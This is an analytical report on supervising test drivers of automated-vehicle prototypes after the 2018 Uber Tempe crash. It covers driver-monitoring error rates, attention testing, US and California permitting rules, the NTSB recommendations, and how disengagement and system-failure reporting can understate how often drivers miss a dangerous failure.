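| Share of intervals in which the driver is inattentive | Correct alerts per 10,000 intervals | False alerts per 10,000 intervals | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 2% | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 199 | 18% |

If monitoring makes drivers more attentive, a larger share of the remaining alerts will be false unless specificity also rises. With a specificity of 99.8 percent and drivers inattentive in 2 percent of intervals, about 90 percent of alerts would be correct, and the driver would hear between one and two false alerts an hour.

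Waiting longer before each alert can reduce false alarms, but it also delays the warning when a driver needs those seconds in an emergency. A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by setting different thresholds for alerting the driver and notifying the supervisor. The driver could hear a quiet chime after looking away for 2 seconds, because a false alarm would do little harm, while the supervisor could receive a report only after a longer look away or several short ones.

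False alerts are unlikely to be spread evenly among drivers. If the software misreads a driver's face because of glasses or a hat, that driver may receive alerts all day and appear to be the least attentive person in the fleet. A developer should test the monitor on each driver before using its data to compare drivers.

### Evidence that monitoring works

A developer that wants to claim credit for driver monitoring in a safety case needs to know how much it lowers the miss probability. Studies of gaze and takeovers only partly answer this, because they usually measure the behaviour a monitor is meant to detect without testing whether the monitor changes it.

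The reaction times that Morales-Alvarez and colleagues measured are an example, because no monitor told their distracted participants to look up.

Deo and Trivedi came closer to testing a monitor. They recorded 11 people using Tesla's automation on Californian freeways and trained a model to estimate readiness from the previous two seconds of behaviour. Its average error was 0.449 on the five-point scale. However, the model predicted human raters' average opinion, so this result does not show that drivers with high scores would take over sooner or more safely.

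In a more recent simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), participants looked at a tablet least often when driving manually, and more often during handovers and takeovers than while the automation was driving. A monitor with one fixed rule might therefore give the most alerts during handovers and takeovers. The finding is also a reason to keep displays simple at those moments, when the driver most needs to see the road.

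A single company's crash counts are unlikely to show whether a driver monitor reduces crashes. Uber's car was the striking vehicle in only two of the 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe. A monitor that halved the number of such crashes would lower the expected count over a similar period from two to one. But even if the monitor had no effect, there would be a 41 percent chance of recording one or none.

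A company could learn more by measuring how long its drivers look away from the road. For a month, it could run the monitor silently in half its cars, with two people in each, and turn on the alerts in the other half, then swap the groups. This would show whether alerts shorten the longest looks away. Someone would have to review the silent recordings promptly so that the company could stop a driver who was watching television.

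### Looking without noticing

The main limitation of gaze monitoring is that a person can look at the road while thinking about something else. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* investigates whether eye movements can reveal this kind of distraction, and how traffic and adaptive cruise control affect those indicators. These effects matter because a fixed stare that suggests daydreaming on a busy street may be normal on an empty one.

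*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a supervisor who has mentally tuned out can easily take tens of seconds to understand the situation again, but an uneventful drive can turn into a fatal crash in about ten seconds or less. A chime can bring the driver's eyes back to the road faster than it restores their understanding of the traffic. This lag matters more when the driver has to decide whether to steer into the next lane than when a pedestrian is directly ahead and the right response is to brake.

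A driver who is watching the road may also not be physically ready to take over. In another task from Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, participants felt for three screws in a bag of small chocolate balls. Their gaze switched from the bag to the road only about once every 20 seconds, probably because they had little need to look at the bag. A gaze camera would have classified them as attentive while their hands were busy.

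Even a perfect gaze monitor would have limited benefit, because drivers can look at a hazard and fail to notice it. Suppose a driver misses 10 percent of hazards, 6 percent because they are looking away and 4 percent because they look but fail to notice. A monitor that prevented four-fifths of the misses caused by looking away would reduce the total to 5.2 percent. If it prevented all of them, the driver would still miss 4 percent of hazards despite having excellent gaze records.

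### Testing attention with planned challenges

A developer can test whether drivers notice what they look at by giving them something to detect. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The equivalent on the road would be to make the car drive dangerously and see whether the test driver intervenes. AVSC's ban on deliberate faults rightly rules this out.

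Under the ban, companies can still use challenges that do not affect how the car drives. A company could place distinctive signs beside its test routes and ask drivers to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they pass one. If 100 drivers each passed three signs a shift, the company would have 300 trials after one day. If the drivers missed none, the company could conclude with 95 percent confidence that they overlook no more than about 1 percent of signs.

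Drivers who missed 1 percent of the signs could still miss more than 1 percent of hazards, because they know what the sign looks like and are waiting for it, while a dangerous failure may be unlike anything they have seen before. The company would also have to move the signs regularly, or drivers would learn where to look. The test is more informative when drivers fail it, since someone who misses a large sign would probably also miss a pedestrian in dark clothing.

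Staged faults on a closed course or in a simulator can replace the part of the test that is too dangerous for the street. AVSC notes that simulators can't fully reproduce the physical sensations of driving. The advantage of simulators for testing attention is that a session can last as long as a real stint and include one silent failure at an unpredictable moment.

Three hundred two-hour sessions would take 600 hours, or three sessions for each of 100 drivers. If every session contained a failure, however, drivers would learn to expect one. If only one session in four did, producing 300 failures would take 2,400 hours. That is a lot of driving, but far less than the 1.2 million hours it would take to encounter 300 natural failures, assuming one per 100,000 miles and an average speed of 25 mph.

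Drivers in a simulator still know that the company is testing them and that nobody can get hurt. The roadside signs can help correct for this. If drivers catch 99 percent of simulated failures but notice only 80 percent of signs on ordinary shifts, the simulator result is probably too optimistic, and the company should adjust it before using it in a safety case.

### Privacy and discipline

Test drivers can reasonably object to a camera that films their faces for hours. It can record signs of illness or the effects of medication as well as inattention, and managers may be tempted to use the footage to judge productivity or attitude. The footage may also become evidence against the driver.

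The strongest argument for monitoring test drivers' attention is that they supervise an unfinished machine among people who never agreed to take part in the test. This justifies monitoring them while the automated driving system is driving, but not filming their breaks or keeping every recording indefinitely. A system could analyse most images inside the car and save only the seconds around an alert. The company would still need a small random sample of other footage, because a monitor with 90 percent sensitivity misses a tenth of inattentive intervals, and reviewers who watched only the alerts would not find them.

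Drivers may also fear losing their jobs over the software's mistakes. In the example above, more than half of the alerts were false, so no company should discipline a driver because of an alert alone. A person should watch the video first, and the driver should be able to see it and dispute the conclusion.

Uber told the NTSB that it used its new system for coaching, which has a practical advantage over punishment. AVSC wants crews to raise safety concerns openly, and drivers who expect to be dismissed for a brief lapse have good reason to keep quiet about their own lapses and their colleagues'. But coaching alone is too weak a response to someone who watches television while supervising a car. Under Uber's old policy, using a phone while operating a vehicle was a critical violation punishable by dismissal, yet half of the 18 drivers Uber caught received more training instead.

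A company can respond to short lapses with coaching or rest, and take a driver off the road immediately if the video shows deliberate phone use. It should also look for patterns that are its own responsibility. For example, if most alerts come in the second hour of a stint, it should shorten the stint before blaming the drivers.

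## Obtaining permission to test

A developer can select, train and film its test drivers however it likes unless a government sets conditions for using the road. In the United States, the federal and state governments share the job of setting these conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and acts on defects, while the states license drivers and regulate how people drive.

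A test car doesn't fit this division well. Its software is part of the vehicle but does the driving, and the person in the driver's seat is there because the software is unfinished. The NTSB noted that it may not be obvious whether the human, the computer, or both control such a car. Each level of government can therefore leave the other to check whether the driver and the software are safe together.

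Neither federal vehicle standards nor ordinary state licensing checks prevented Uber from testing its car. The Volvo met the federal standards that applied to it, even after sensors and computers were added. Disabling its automatic emergency braking did not break a federal standard, because none required cars to have it. NHTSA had no standard for an automated driving system (ADS). Vasquez, the safety driver, had a valid driving licence, which is what a state ordinarily checks.

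Developers have also disputed whether a supervised prototype needs special permission. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in prototypes in San Francisco without a California test permit. It argued that its cars needed constant human supervision and so were not autonomous under state law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved its cars to Arizona.

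California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft of the state's new rules before adoption, counts a car designed to reach Level 3 or above as a test vehicle whether or not somebody is supervising it. This rejects Uber's reading, which would have exempted a prototype from the rules for testing prototypes if it had a test driver. The DMV may look beyond the company's own description, for example to demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage.

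### Three states around the time of the crash

Arizona, California and Pennsylvania asked developers for very different things when a test driver was aboard.

| State | What the developer had to do | What the state reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Follow the laws that apply to ordinary cars | Nothing specific to testing |
| California | Obtain a permit, train its drivers and test first in controlled conditions | The application and supporting documents |
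| Pennsylvania, from July 2018 | Under a voluntary permit, accept 12 safety criteria and plan for training, fatigue and inattention | The plan, including any case for using one person above 25 mph |

Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to automated vehicles by executive order in 2015. For operating the automated driving system, the order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, set conditions for cars with nobody inside. Their developers had to state in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe state after a failure, and satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The state's transport department had no process for checking these statements.

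A developer with a person in the test vehicle did not have to submit even that, so Uber submitted nothing. Arizona in effect treated the test driver as a sufficient safeguard without asking who the driver was, how the company had trained them or whether anyone monitored them.

California had required permits since September 2014. Test drivers needed special training and had to be either controlling the car or actively monitoring it. The DMV read each application and could ask for more information, but each company certified that its own drivers were competent.

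California's permit process would probably not have stopped Uber from testing. The company's training course and phone ban would have looked respectable in an application. Uber obtained a Californian permit in March 2017, when its cars still carried two people. The rules required only one, so later cutting the crew to one would not have broken them.

Pennsylvania had no testing guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. Members of the task force that wrote the July 2018 guidance told the NTSB that the crash and the way Uber had been testing significantly influenced them. Under the guidance, developers testing on roads with speed limits above 25 mph had to put a second person in the front of the car or present evidence of an enhanced training plan for a single driver.

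Above 25 mph, a developer could give the safety driver more training instead of putting a second employee in the vehicle, but training does little for a driver who is looking at a phone. The permit was also voluntary.

In practice, the arrangement worked better than its wording suggests. All six companies testing in Pennsylvania in 2019 had applied for a permit, and all used two people. The state's transport department returned every application for clarification or more documents before approving it, so it evidently reviewed them critically. But the department was assessing plans, and none of the conditions the NTSB describes involved measuring how often a company's drivers missed a hazard.

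Pennsylvania's Act 130 of 2022 replaced the voluntary permit with a certificate that companies must obtain from the transport department. It also allows the department to authorise vehicles with nobody aboard, which the state's vehicle code had previously ruled out.

Arizona's legislature wrote rules for automated vehicles into law in 2021, but did not create an application process for testing with a driver. Twenty-one states had no rules on ADS testing in June 2019, and the rules in the other 29 varied widely. The NTSB preferred California's and Pennsylvania's approaches to Arizona's, but acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules improved safety.

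### The NTSB's six recommendations

The NTSB can't make rules, so in letters dated 11 December 2019 it sent six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing officials (NTSB, 2019).

| Recommendation | Addressee | Request | Recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing | Open, unacceptable response |
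| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how developers monitor their drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and driver inattention | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to require and review such applications | Closed 15 December 2020 |
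| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish its safety management system | Closed, with conflicting dates |

The open entries come from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, which the agency updated on 21 April 2026. The NTSB had asked for replies within 90 days, but more than six years later it still listed Arizona's reply as awaited.

The closing dates come from NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which gives 26 April 2024 for the recommendation to Uber. However, Aurora, which had by then bought Uber's automated driving division, published an interview in June 2021 in which the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, discussed the closure as a recent event (Aurora, 2021). The 2024 date may record a later administrative change, but neither source explains the difference.

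According to the interview, the NTSB closed the recommendation as "Exceeds Recommended Action". Sumwalt said that only five other highway recommendations had received that classification since 2010, and praised the division for promoting safety management systems to the rest of the industry. This is a strong endorsement, although it appeared on the website of the company that benefited from it. It came about two years after Uber had told investigators that full implementation would take four or five years.

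In the two closed recommendations, the NTSB asked a company to reform itself and an association, AAMVA, to inform and encourage its members. AAMVA could do this without any state changing its rules. Carrying out any of the four open recommendations would have required a government to obtain or evaluate a developer's safety plan.

### What NHTSA did instead

NHTSA had been publishing guidance since 2016. In its first policy, the agency proposed a safety self-assessment report and suggested that it might one day make the report compulsory. The second policy, in 2017, listed 12 safety topics for the report but left submission voluntary and did not require NHTSA's approval. The guidance on test drivers only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's engagement was "reasonable and appropriate".

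By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 held California permits to test with a driver. The assessments varied greatly in detail and topics covered. Pennsylvania accepted them in place of its own risk plan, and two developers took that option. The state could question the assessments it received, but it could not rely on NHTSA having read them first.

NHTSA (2020) answered the two recommendations in March 2020. Acting administrator James Owens wrote that the agency knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate this information for safety. He called voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and said mandatory reports would not be appropriate at that time. He asked the NTSB to classify the response as acceptable, but the NTSB did not.

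Owens had a point about the software, as the NTSB itself recognised how difficult it would be to write a standard measure of how well an ADS perceives the road. But the NTSB had also asked whether companies had adequate safeguards for testing, including monitoring of the driver. A reviewer can ask whether a car has a driver-facing camera, who watches the footage and how often, even without an industry consensus on perception software. Those questions would have exposed the poor monitoring of drivers that was Uber's main weakness in 2018.

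When NHTSA later asked for comments on a possible federal safety framework, NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) again raised the same issues, including risk management for road tests, state oversight and driver engagement.

NHTSA came closer to the NTSB's idea in January 2025, when it proposed a national programme called AV STEP. Participating companies would have given the agency more information about their operations, including independent assessments of their safety practices. NHTSA's review of this information would have been a real check on a company's evidence. But participation would have been voluntary, so a company with weak supervision of its drivers could have stayed out.

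The federal proposals of 2026 mostly concern the vehicle. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a June proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation. A developer that removed the pedal from a prototype would have to give its test driver another way to stop the car. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Such requirements could make prototypes safer if they applied during testing, but a state could not use them to check whether the person supervising a prototype was paying attention.

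In April 2026, the NTSB still found no federal risk-management requirements for testing an ADS on public roads. Federal crash reporting is compulsory, but it applies only after a crash. For permission to start testing, NHTSA accepts whatever a developer chooses to publish, and the states decide whether to ask for more.

### California's 2026 rules

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of new rules on 28 April. The rules, which the department calls the most comprehensive in the nation, allow heavy automated trucks in the state for the first time.

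The new definition of a test driver is more specific than the old one. The California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, in force in 2024, required a driver who was not controlling the car to be actively monitoring "the vehicle's operations" and able to take over. Under the new text, the driver is expected to monitor the driving environment and supervise both the vehicle and the ADS. The California DMV explains these as three separate things to watch: what is happening around the car, how its steering and brakes respond, and how the ADS reacts to its surroundings.

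Under the old wording, a driver studying a display could have claimed to be monitoring the vehicle's operations. The new wording closes this small loophole, because such a driver could hardly claim to be monitoring the road. It also covers both things Vasquez failed to monitor in Tempe.

The definition also requires the driver to be able to take over "immediately", but it does not specify a time in seconds. The company still certifies to the DMV that each driver is competent. A clearer job description may help a company write its training course, and it gives the DMV a stronger basis for complaint after a lapse, but it is not evidence that drivers do the job.

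The rules also introduce the safety case into the permit process. The developer must describe its argument that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk and explain how its evidence supports that argument. It does not have to submit all the evidence, which the DMV believes could be too technical and voluminous. The DMV may have outside experts review the description under a duty of confidentiality.

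*Express Terms* lists 14 core elements for the description. One covers changes to the original vehicle and suggests describing how they affect the vehicle's built-in safety features. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking, and a candid answer would have revealed this, but no government had asked about it in 2018. Another element requires a safety management system, with examples of incidents the company detected and how it dealt with them. Uber had no such system at the time of the crash.

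The list requires a description of how the company trains remote staff, but not of how it trains test drivers, whose qualifications and training the regulations cover in separate sections. A developer could describe test driver training under safety management or human-machine interaction. A good reviewer would ask for this description, since during early testing the driver is the main reason to believe that an unfinished ADS will not hurt anyone.

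The DMV may also get its fullest look at the company's safety argument late, when the test driver is about to leave the car. Most of the elements apply to testing with or without a driver, but the submission requirement that the DMV explains in its reasons applies to driverless permits.

The DMV also dropped a draft rule that would have required companies to send a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change. Developers had objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be burdensome. Companies now provide the description with an application or when the DMV asks. Testing permits last two years, and a company might update its software dozens of times in that period, so if the department wants a current account, it will have to request one.

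### From test driver to empty seat

A developer in California must now go through three stages in order: testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. Before applying for any test permit, it must also have tested the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable.

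A company that wants to extend driverless testing to a new operational design domain must first test there with a driver. This is one of the better rules, because a car that drives well in quiet suburbs may still make new mistakes on a busy arterial road. Truck developers can count some miles from other states towards their total if the DMV judges that conditions there are the same or comparable.

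Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reported on 17 August that Aurora and Kodiak had received the state's first permits for self-driving trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, also describes testing going ahead while the union challenges the DMV in court. More broadly, Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, found public wariness and opposition to driverless trucks as states drafted their own regulations.

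### What the required miles show about the driver

The 50,000 miles California now requires for cars is not much driving. Ten cars averaging 25 mph for eight hours a day would cover it in 25 days. Uber's fleet had driven its Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the fleet had driven 560,000 miles there, over eleven times California's current requirement for cars and more than its requirement for heavy trucks.

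Test miles are evidence of how good the test drivers are only if the ADS fails often enough to test them. The following table shows how high the drivers' miss probability could still be, at 95 percent confidence, if they corrected every dangerous failure in those miles.

| Dangerous failures | Failures in 50,000 miles | Highest plausible miss probability | Failures in 500,000 miles | Highest plausible miss probability |
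|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 50 | 5.8% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 5 | 45% | 50 | 5.8% |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 0 or 1 | No useful limit | 5 | 45% |

If an automated system fails often, 50,000 miles of testing can support a claim that safety drivers miss fewer than one failure in ten. A system that fails once in 10,000 miles would produce only about five failures over that distance, and even if the drivers caught all of them, their true miss rate could still be almost half. The developer would need about 290,000 miles to justify the usual assumption that drivers miss one failure in ten.

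Testing with a driver aboard can also make the ADS look safer than it is. Suppose it fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles and its drivers miss 2 percent of those failures. Over 50,000 miles, the drivers have a better than one-in-three chance of catching all 50. If they did, the first stage would look flawless to the public, but the same car without a driver would have about 50 uncorrected dangerous failures over the next 50,000 miles.

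The DMV considers mileage when it judges an application, but it also asks for the safety-case description, crash reports and data on system failures. This evidence should help it distinguish an ADS that drives safely on its own from one that often needs its safety driver to step in. How well it can do so depends on how completely companies report the failures that their drivers catch.

The mileage total is therefore best understood as a minimum amount of experience. It prevents a company from removing the driver after a few weeks of demonstrations, and it gives engineers time to find common faults. To assess the driver, a regulator would need other data, such as results from surprise tests in a simulator or the number of long glances away from the road per hour. California could ask for these data without changing the mileage requirement.

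### Trials without a permit in the United Kingdom

The British government's *Code of Practice: automated vehicle trialling* explains that a company can test an automated vehicle on any public road without a special permit if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, inside or outside it, is ready, able and willing to take control.

The code also advises companies to train their safety drivers, guard against fatigue, prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version of it. The code is not law, but ignoring it may count against a company in a legal dispute. Britain gives developers much fuller advice than Arizona did in 2018 and expects them to make some of their reasoning public. Like Arizona then, it leaves the company to decide whether its driver is good enough before the first trip.

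### When a regulator withdraws permission

Regulators can also enforce requirements for test drivers after testing has begun. In May 2022, California's DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with drivers because the company had failed to monitor its test drivers' driving records. The department had found numerous violations on active test drivers' records while reviewing the company's application to renew the permit.

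California already had a mechanism to prevent this. Before applying for a test permit, a developer has to join the state's Employer Pull Notice Program, which notifies employers when an entry such as a conviction or licence suspension appears on an employee's driving record. Pony.ai, like Uber with its in-car cameras, had a source of information about its drivers but did not use it properly.

The revocation is the clearest case of a regulator checking facts about test drivers instead of accepting a company's assurance. The DMV could do this because it keeps driving records itself. Speeding tickets are relevant to whether someone should supervise a prototype, but they are a poor measure of how well that person watches a car that rarely needs intervention. Vasquez's speeding violations, for example, were no indication that she would watch television at work.

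In other enforcement actions, regulators have treated the test driver as the solution. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, but left its permit to test with drivers in place. That was reasonable, since an attentive driver would make most prototypes safer, but the DMV was again relying on the company to keep its drivers attentive.

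Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, although it had never required the company to apply for permission. Other developers could continue testing there as Uber had, at night and at 45 mph, with one person in the car.

California's new rules let the DMV restrict a company's testing programme without stopping it. The department can limit the company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it tests. If a company's drivers repeatedly respond late, for example, the department could limit its cars to 25 mph. To do this before a crash, the department would need to know that the drivers were responding late.

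## Reporting disengagements and system failures

Until April 2026, California's main regular data on how prototypes behaved between crashes came from annual disengagement reports, which the state then replaced with monthly reports of system failures. Both kinds of report depend on test drivers, because a silent failure usually enters the record only if a driver notices it and takes over. Neither measures the drivers directly.

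### What companies had to file

Under former section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, switching off the automated mode with a test driver aboard counted as a disengagement only if a failure of the technology was detected or safe operation required the driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". A driver who switched off the ADS to park at the end of a shift did not have to report it.

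Each report covered December through the following November. For each disengagement, companies gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who had initiated it (the ADS, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). They also listed each vehicle's automated mileage by month. They did not have to state how quickly the driver responded or how close the car came to hitting anything.

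According to Google figures reported by Automotive Fleet, the company's test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond when the software prompted them to take control. That is fast, but the average covers only failures that triggered a prompt.

The last annual reports came out in February 2026. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test* (2026). They had driven 4,498,066 miles the year before, 3,945,171 of them with a test driver aboard (California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). Much of the growth came from cars with nobody in the driver's seat, which drove 4.192 million of the latest miles, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s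 April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compared three companies in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

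Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements, down from 2,044 the year before. Consumer Watchdog concluded that the cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention, but 646 miles is an average, so individual stretches could be longer. If disengagements happened at random, about a third of the stretches between them would exceed 700 miles.

The differences between the companies' totals are too large to be due to chance. They could come from better software, easier roads, less cautious safety drivers or different ideas of what to report, and the totals do not show which.

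### Two accounts of the old rule

When the California DMV explained in 2026 why it was abolishing disengagement reports, it wrote that the old section had "required reporting any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. The regulation's own definition is narrower. AVSC's guidance quotes it, and the California State Assembly's 2026 briefing repeats it.

The text is clear on routine switch-offs, and the DMV's account is wrong. Precautionary takeovers are harder to classify. A driver who brakes because a cyclist might swerve acts before knowing whether the ADS would have responded safely. The company decides later whether safe operation "required" the takeover, so two honest companies could report the same event differently.

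The California DMV's main complaint was that the reports were full of routine events, but companies never had to report those. The department could have kept the reports and enforced or clarified its own definition of a disengagement. The AAA motoring clubs had requested a similar change in an earlier rulemaking, asking for more specific and consistent reporting of disengagements and crashes.

### Why fewer takeovers can mean worse supervision

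*California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a commentary on an earlier year's figures, argues that companies vary too much in what they classify as a disengagement. It also notes that companies tell their drivers to take over whenever they have any concern, and that often there was no real problem. A company with cautious drivers will therefore look worse than one whose drivers wait longer to take over.

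Suppose two firms each drive 10,000 miles with the same software on the same roads. In each fleet, the ADS starts to mishandle 50 situations. It would recover by itself in 44 of them, but the other six would be dangerous without a takeover. Firm A's drivers take over at the first doubt in all 50 situations. Firm B's drivers wait to see whether the ADS recovers. They take over in five of the six dangerous situations and miss the sixth, but nobody happens to be in the car's path.

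| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 50 | 5 |
| Miles per takeover | 200 | 2,000 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 44 | 0 |
| Dangerous failures missed | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Firm B appears ten times better, although its software is identical and its supervision is worse. Its rate measures how often its drivers acted, so it leaves out the failure they missed. Firm A's rate reflects how often its drivers had doubts, even though the ADS would usually have recovered without them. Firm A's record of catching all six failures is also weak evidence, since it is consistent with a miss probability as high as 39 percent.

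The number of takeovers is N(1 − m) + U, where N is the number of dangerous failures, m is the probability that the driver misses one, and U is the number of unnecessary takeovers. A company can lower the total by improving its software, which reduces N, or by telling its drivers to be less cautious, which reduces U. The total also falls if the drivers become complacent, which raises m. If U is zero and m rises from 10 to 50 percent, the company will report 44 percent fewer takeovers with no improvement in its software.

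Consumer Watchdog defended the reports in 2018, after 20 companies had filed them for the previous year. The group said that crash and disengagement reports "give the public a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International. Researchers also used the reports to learn about the technology. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), for example, drew on California's reports to study the limitations of automated vehicles.

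The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* argues that the lack of public data makes it unfeasible for cities to assess automated vehicles objectively.

There is a good case for publishing disengagement reports, but not for ranking companies by them. The descriptions of what went wrong were more useful than the totals, and a sudden change such as Nuro's gave outsiders a reason to ask questions.

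### California's replacement

The California DMV originally planned to collect more disengagement data. Its 2024 draft would have made the reports monthly, a change that San Francisco's transport agency welcomed (SFMTA, 2024). In December 2025, the DMV instead announced that reports of system failures would replace disengagement reports (*DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*).

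Developers had asked for the change. The California DMV describes the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting and says companies argued that other measures were more directly connected to safety. The DMV agreed, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the new reports should concentrate on events relevant to safety and avoid burdensome reporting of routine ones.

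The replacement category in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to one. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, braking and watching for hazards. A relevant failure is a malfunction, in the ADS or another vehicle system, that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of that work "on a sustained basis". The definition includes situations in which ADS performance is "degraded or inhibited".

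Under the new rule, the DMV receives the data monthly instead of yearly. The data include the time of each failure and coordinates accurate to about 36 feet, so the DMV could notice that a company's cars keep failing at the same junction. It can also demand sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before a failure. Companies must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless, so they can't use simulations to justify leaving failures out of their reports.

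But the new reports contain even less about the driver than the old ones. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has columns for the permit, date, time, location and cause, but not for who initiated the takeover. With the old reports, readers could separate failures the ADS had alerted the driver to from those the driver had noticed unaided, which are a harder test of the driver.

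The reported cause of a disengagement may not be very informative. The regulation calls for a plain-language description, but the template tells companies to enter numbers from a list of nine categories. Failing to recognise a pedestrian and choosing the wrong lane could both appear as "1", the number for a software issue.

SFMTA (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but called the new term "deeply problematic" because it "appears to be entirely subjective". It asked the DMV to let the public review the templates and judge whether they would make reporting more consistent. It also worried that the DMV was moving away from its past leadership in making such data public. Neither the old section nor the new one requires the DMV to publish what it receives.

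The reporting requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, a delay the DMV had proposed in January (California DMV's *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty* (2026)). If the 120 days ran from 28 April, when the DMV adopted the rules, reporting would have begun on 26 August 2026, with the first reports due in mid-September.

The last annual reports covered the period up to 30 November 2025, and the new rules removed the annual reporting requirement before the next reports were due. Almost nine months of takeovers may therefore not appear in any routine report. However, a company applying to expand its driverless testing must submit a year of failure data.

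### Would the Tempe failure have counted?

If Vasquez had been watching the road during a test in California and had braked three seconds before reaching Herzberg, her company would have had to report the takeover under the old rule, because it was needed for safe operation. Nobody would have had to establish what was wrong with the car.

Under the new rule, the company first has to decide whether the ADS malfunctioned. No component of Uber's car had broken, and the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history as designed, so a company could argue that this was a design limitation, not a malfunction. It could also argue that nothing prevented the ADS from driving "on a sustained basis", because it had driven normally for 19 minutes and misjudged one pedestrian for a few seconds.

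The broader reading seems better. The California DMV includes recognising and classifying objects in its definition of the driving task, and an ADS that keeps changing its classification of a pedestrian does not perform that task reliably. The list of causes also includes software issues and the actions of other road users, so the DMV evidently meant more than broken parts. The DMV could easily settle the matter by adding a sentence saying that a wrong classification or prediction counts even if every component works as designed. Without that sentence, companies that read the rule narrowly will report fewer failures than those that read it broadly, an inconsistency that was the main weakness of the old reports.

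Both rules have a larger gap when the driver does not respond. The California DMV confirms that the new reporting duty applies only when a test driver takes over. If the driver never does, there is no takeover to report, and the failure becomes known only if the car hits something.

| After a dangerous failure of the ADS | Takeover or failure report | Crash report |
|---|---|---|
| The driver takes over with time to spare | Yes, if the company decides it qualifies | No |
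| The driver takes over just in time | The same entry | No |
| The driver misses it and nobody is in the way | No | No |
| The driver misses it and the car hits someone | No | Yes |

A count of takeovers shows little about their timing. Vasquez turned the wheel just before impact, and because steering disengaged Uber's system, a company could technically have recorded this as a takeover, just as it would have recorded one made three seconds earlier.

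Even combined, takeover and crash reports understate how often safety drivers miss dangerous failures. Suppose a fleet has 100 dangerous failures and its drivers miss ten, one of which leads to a crash because another road user is in the way. The company reports 90 takeovers and one crash, but not the other nine misses. Someone working from these reports would calculate a miss probability of 1 in 91, or 1.1 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent.

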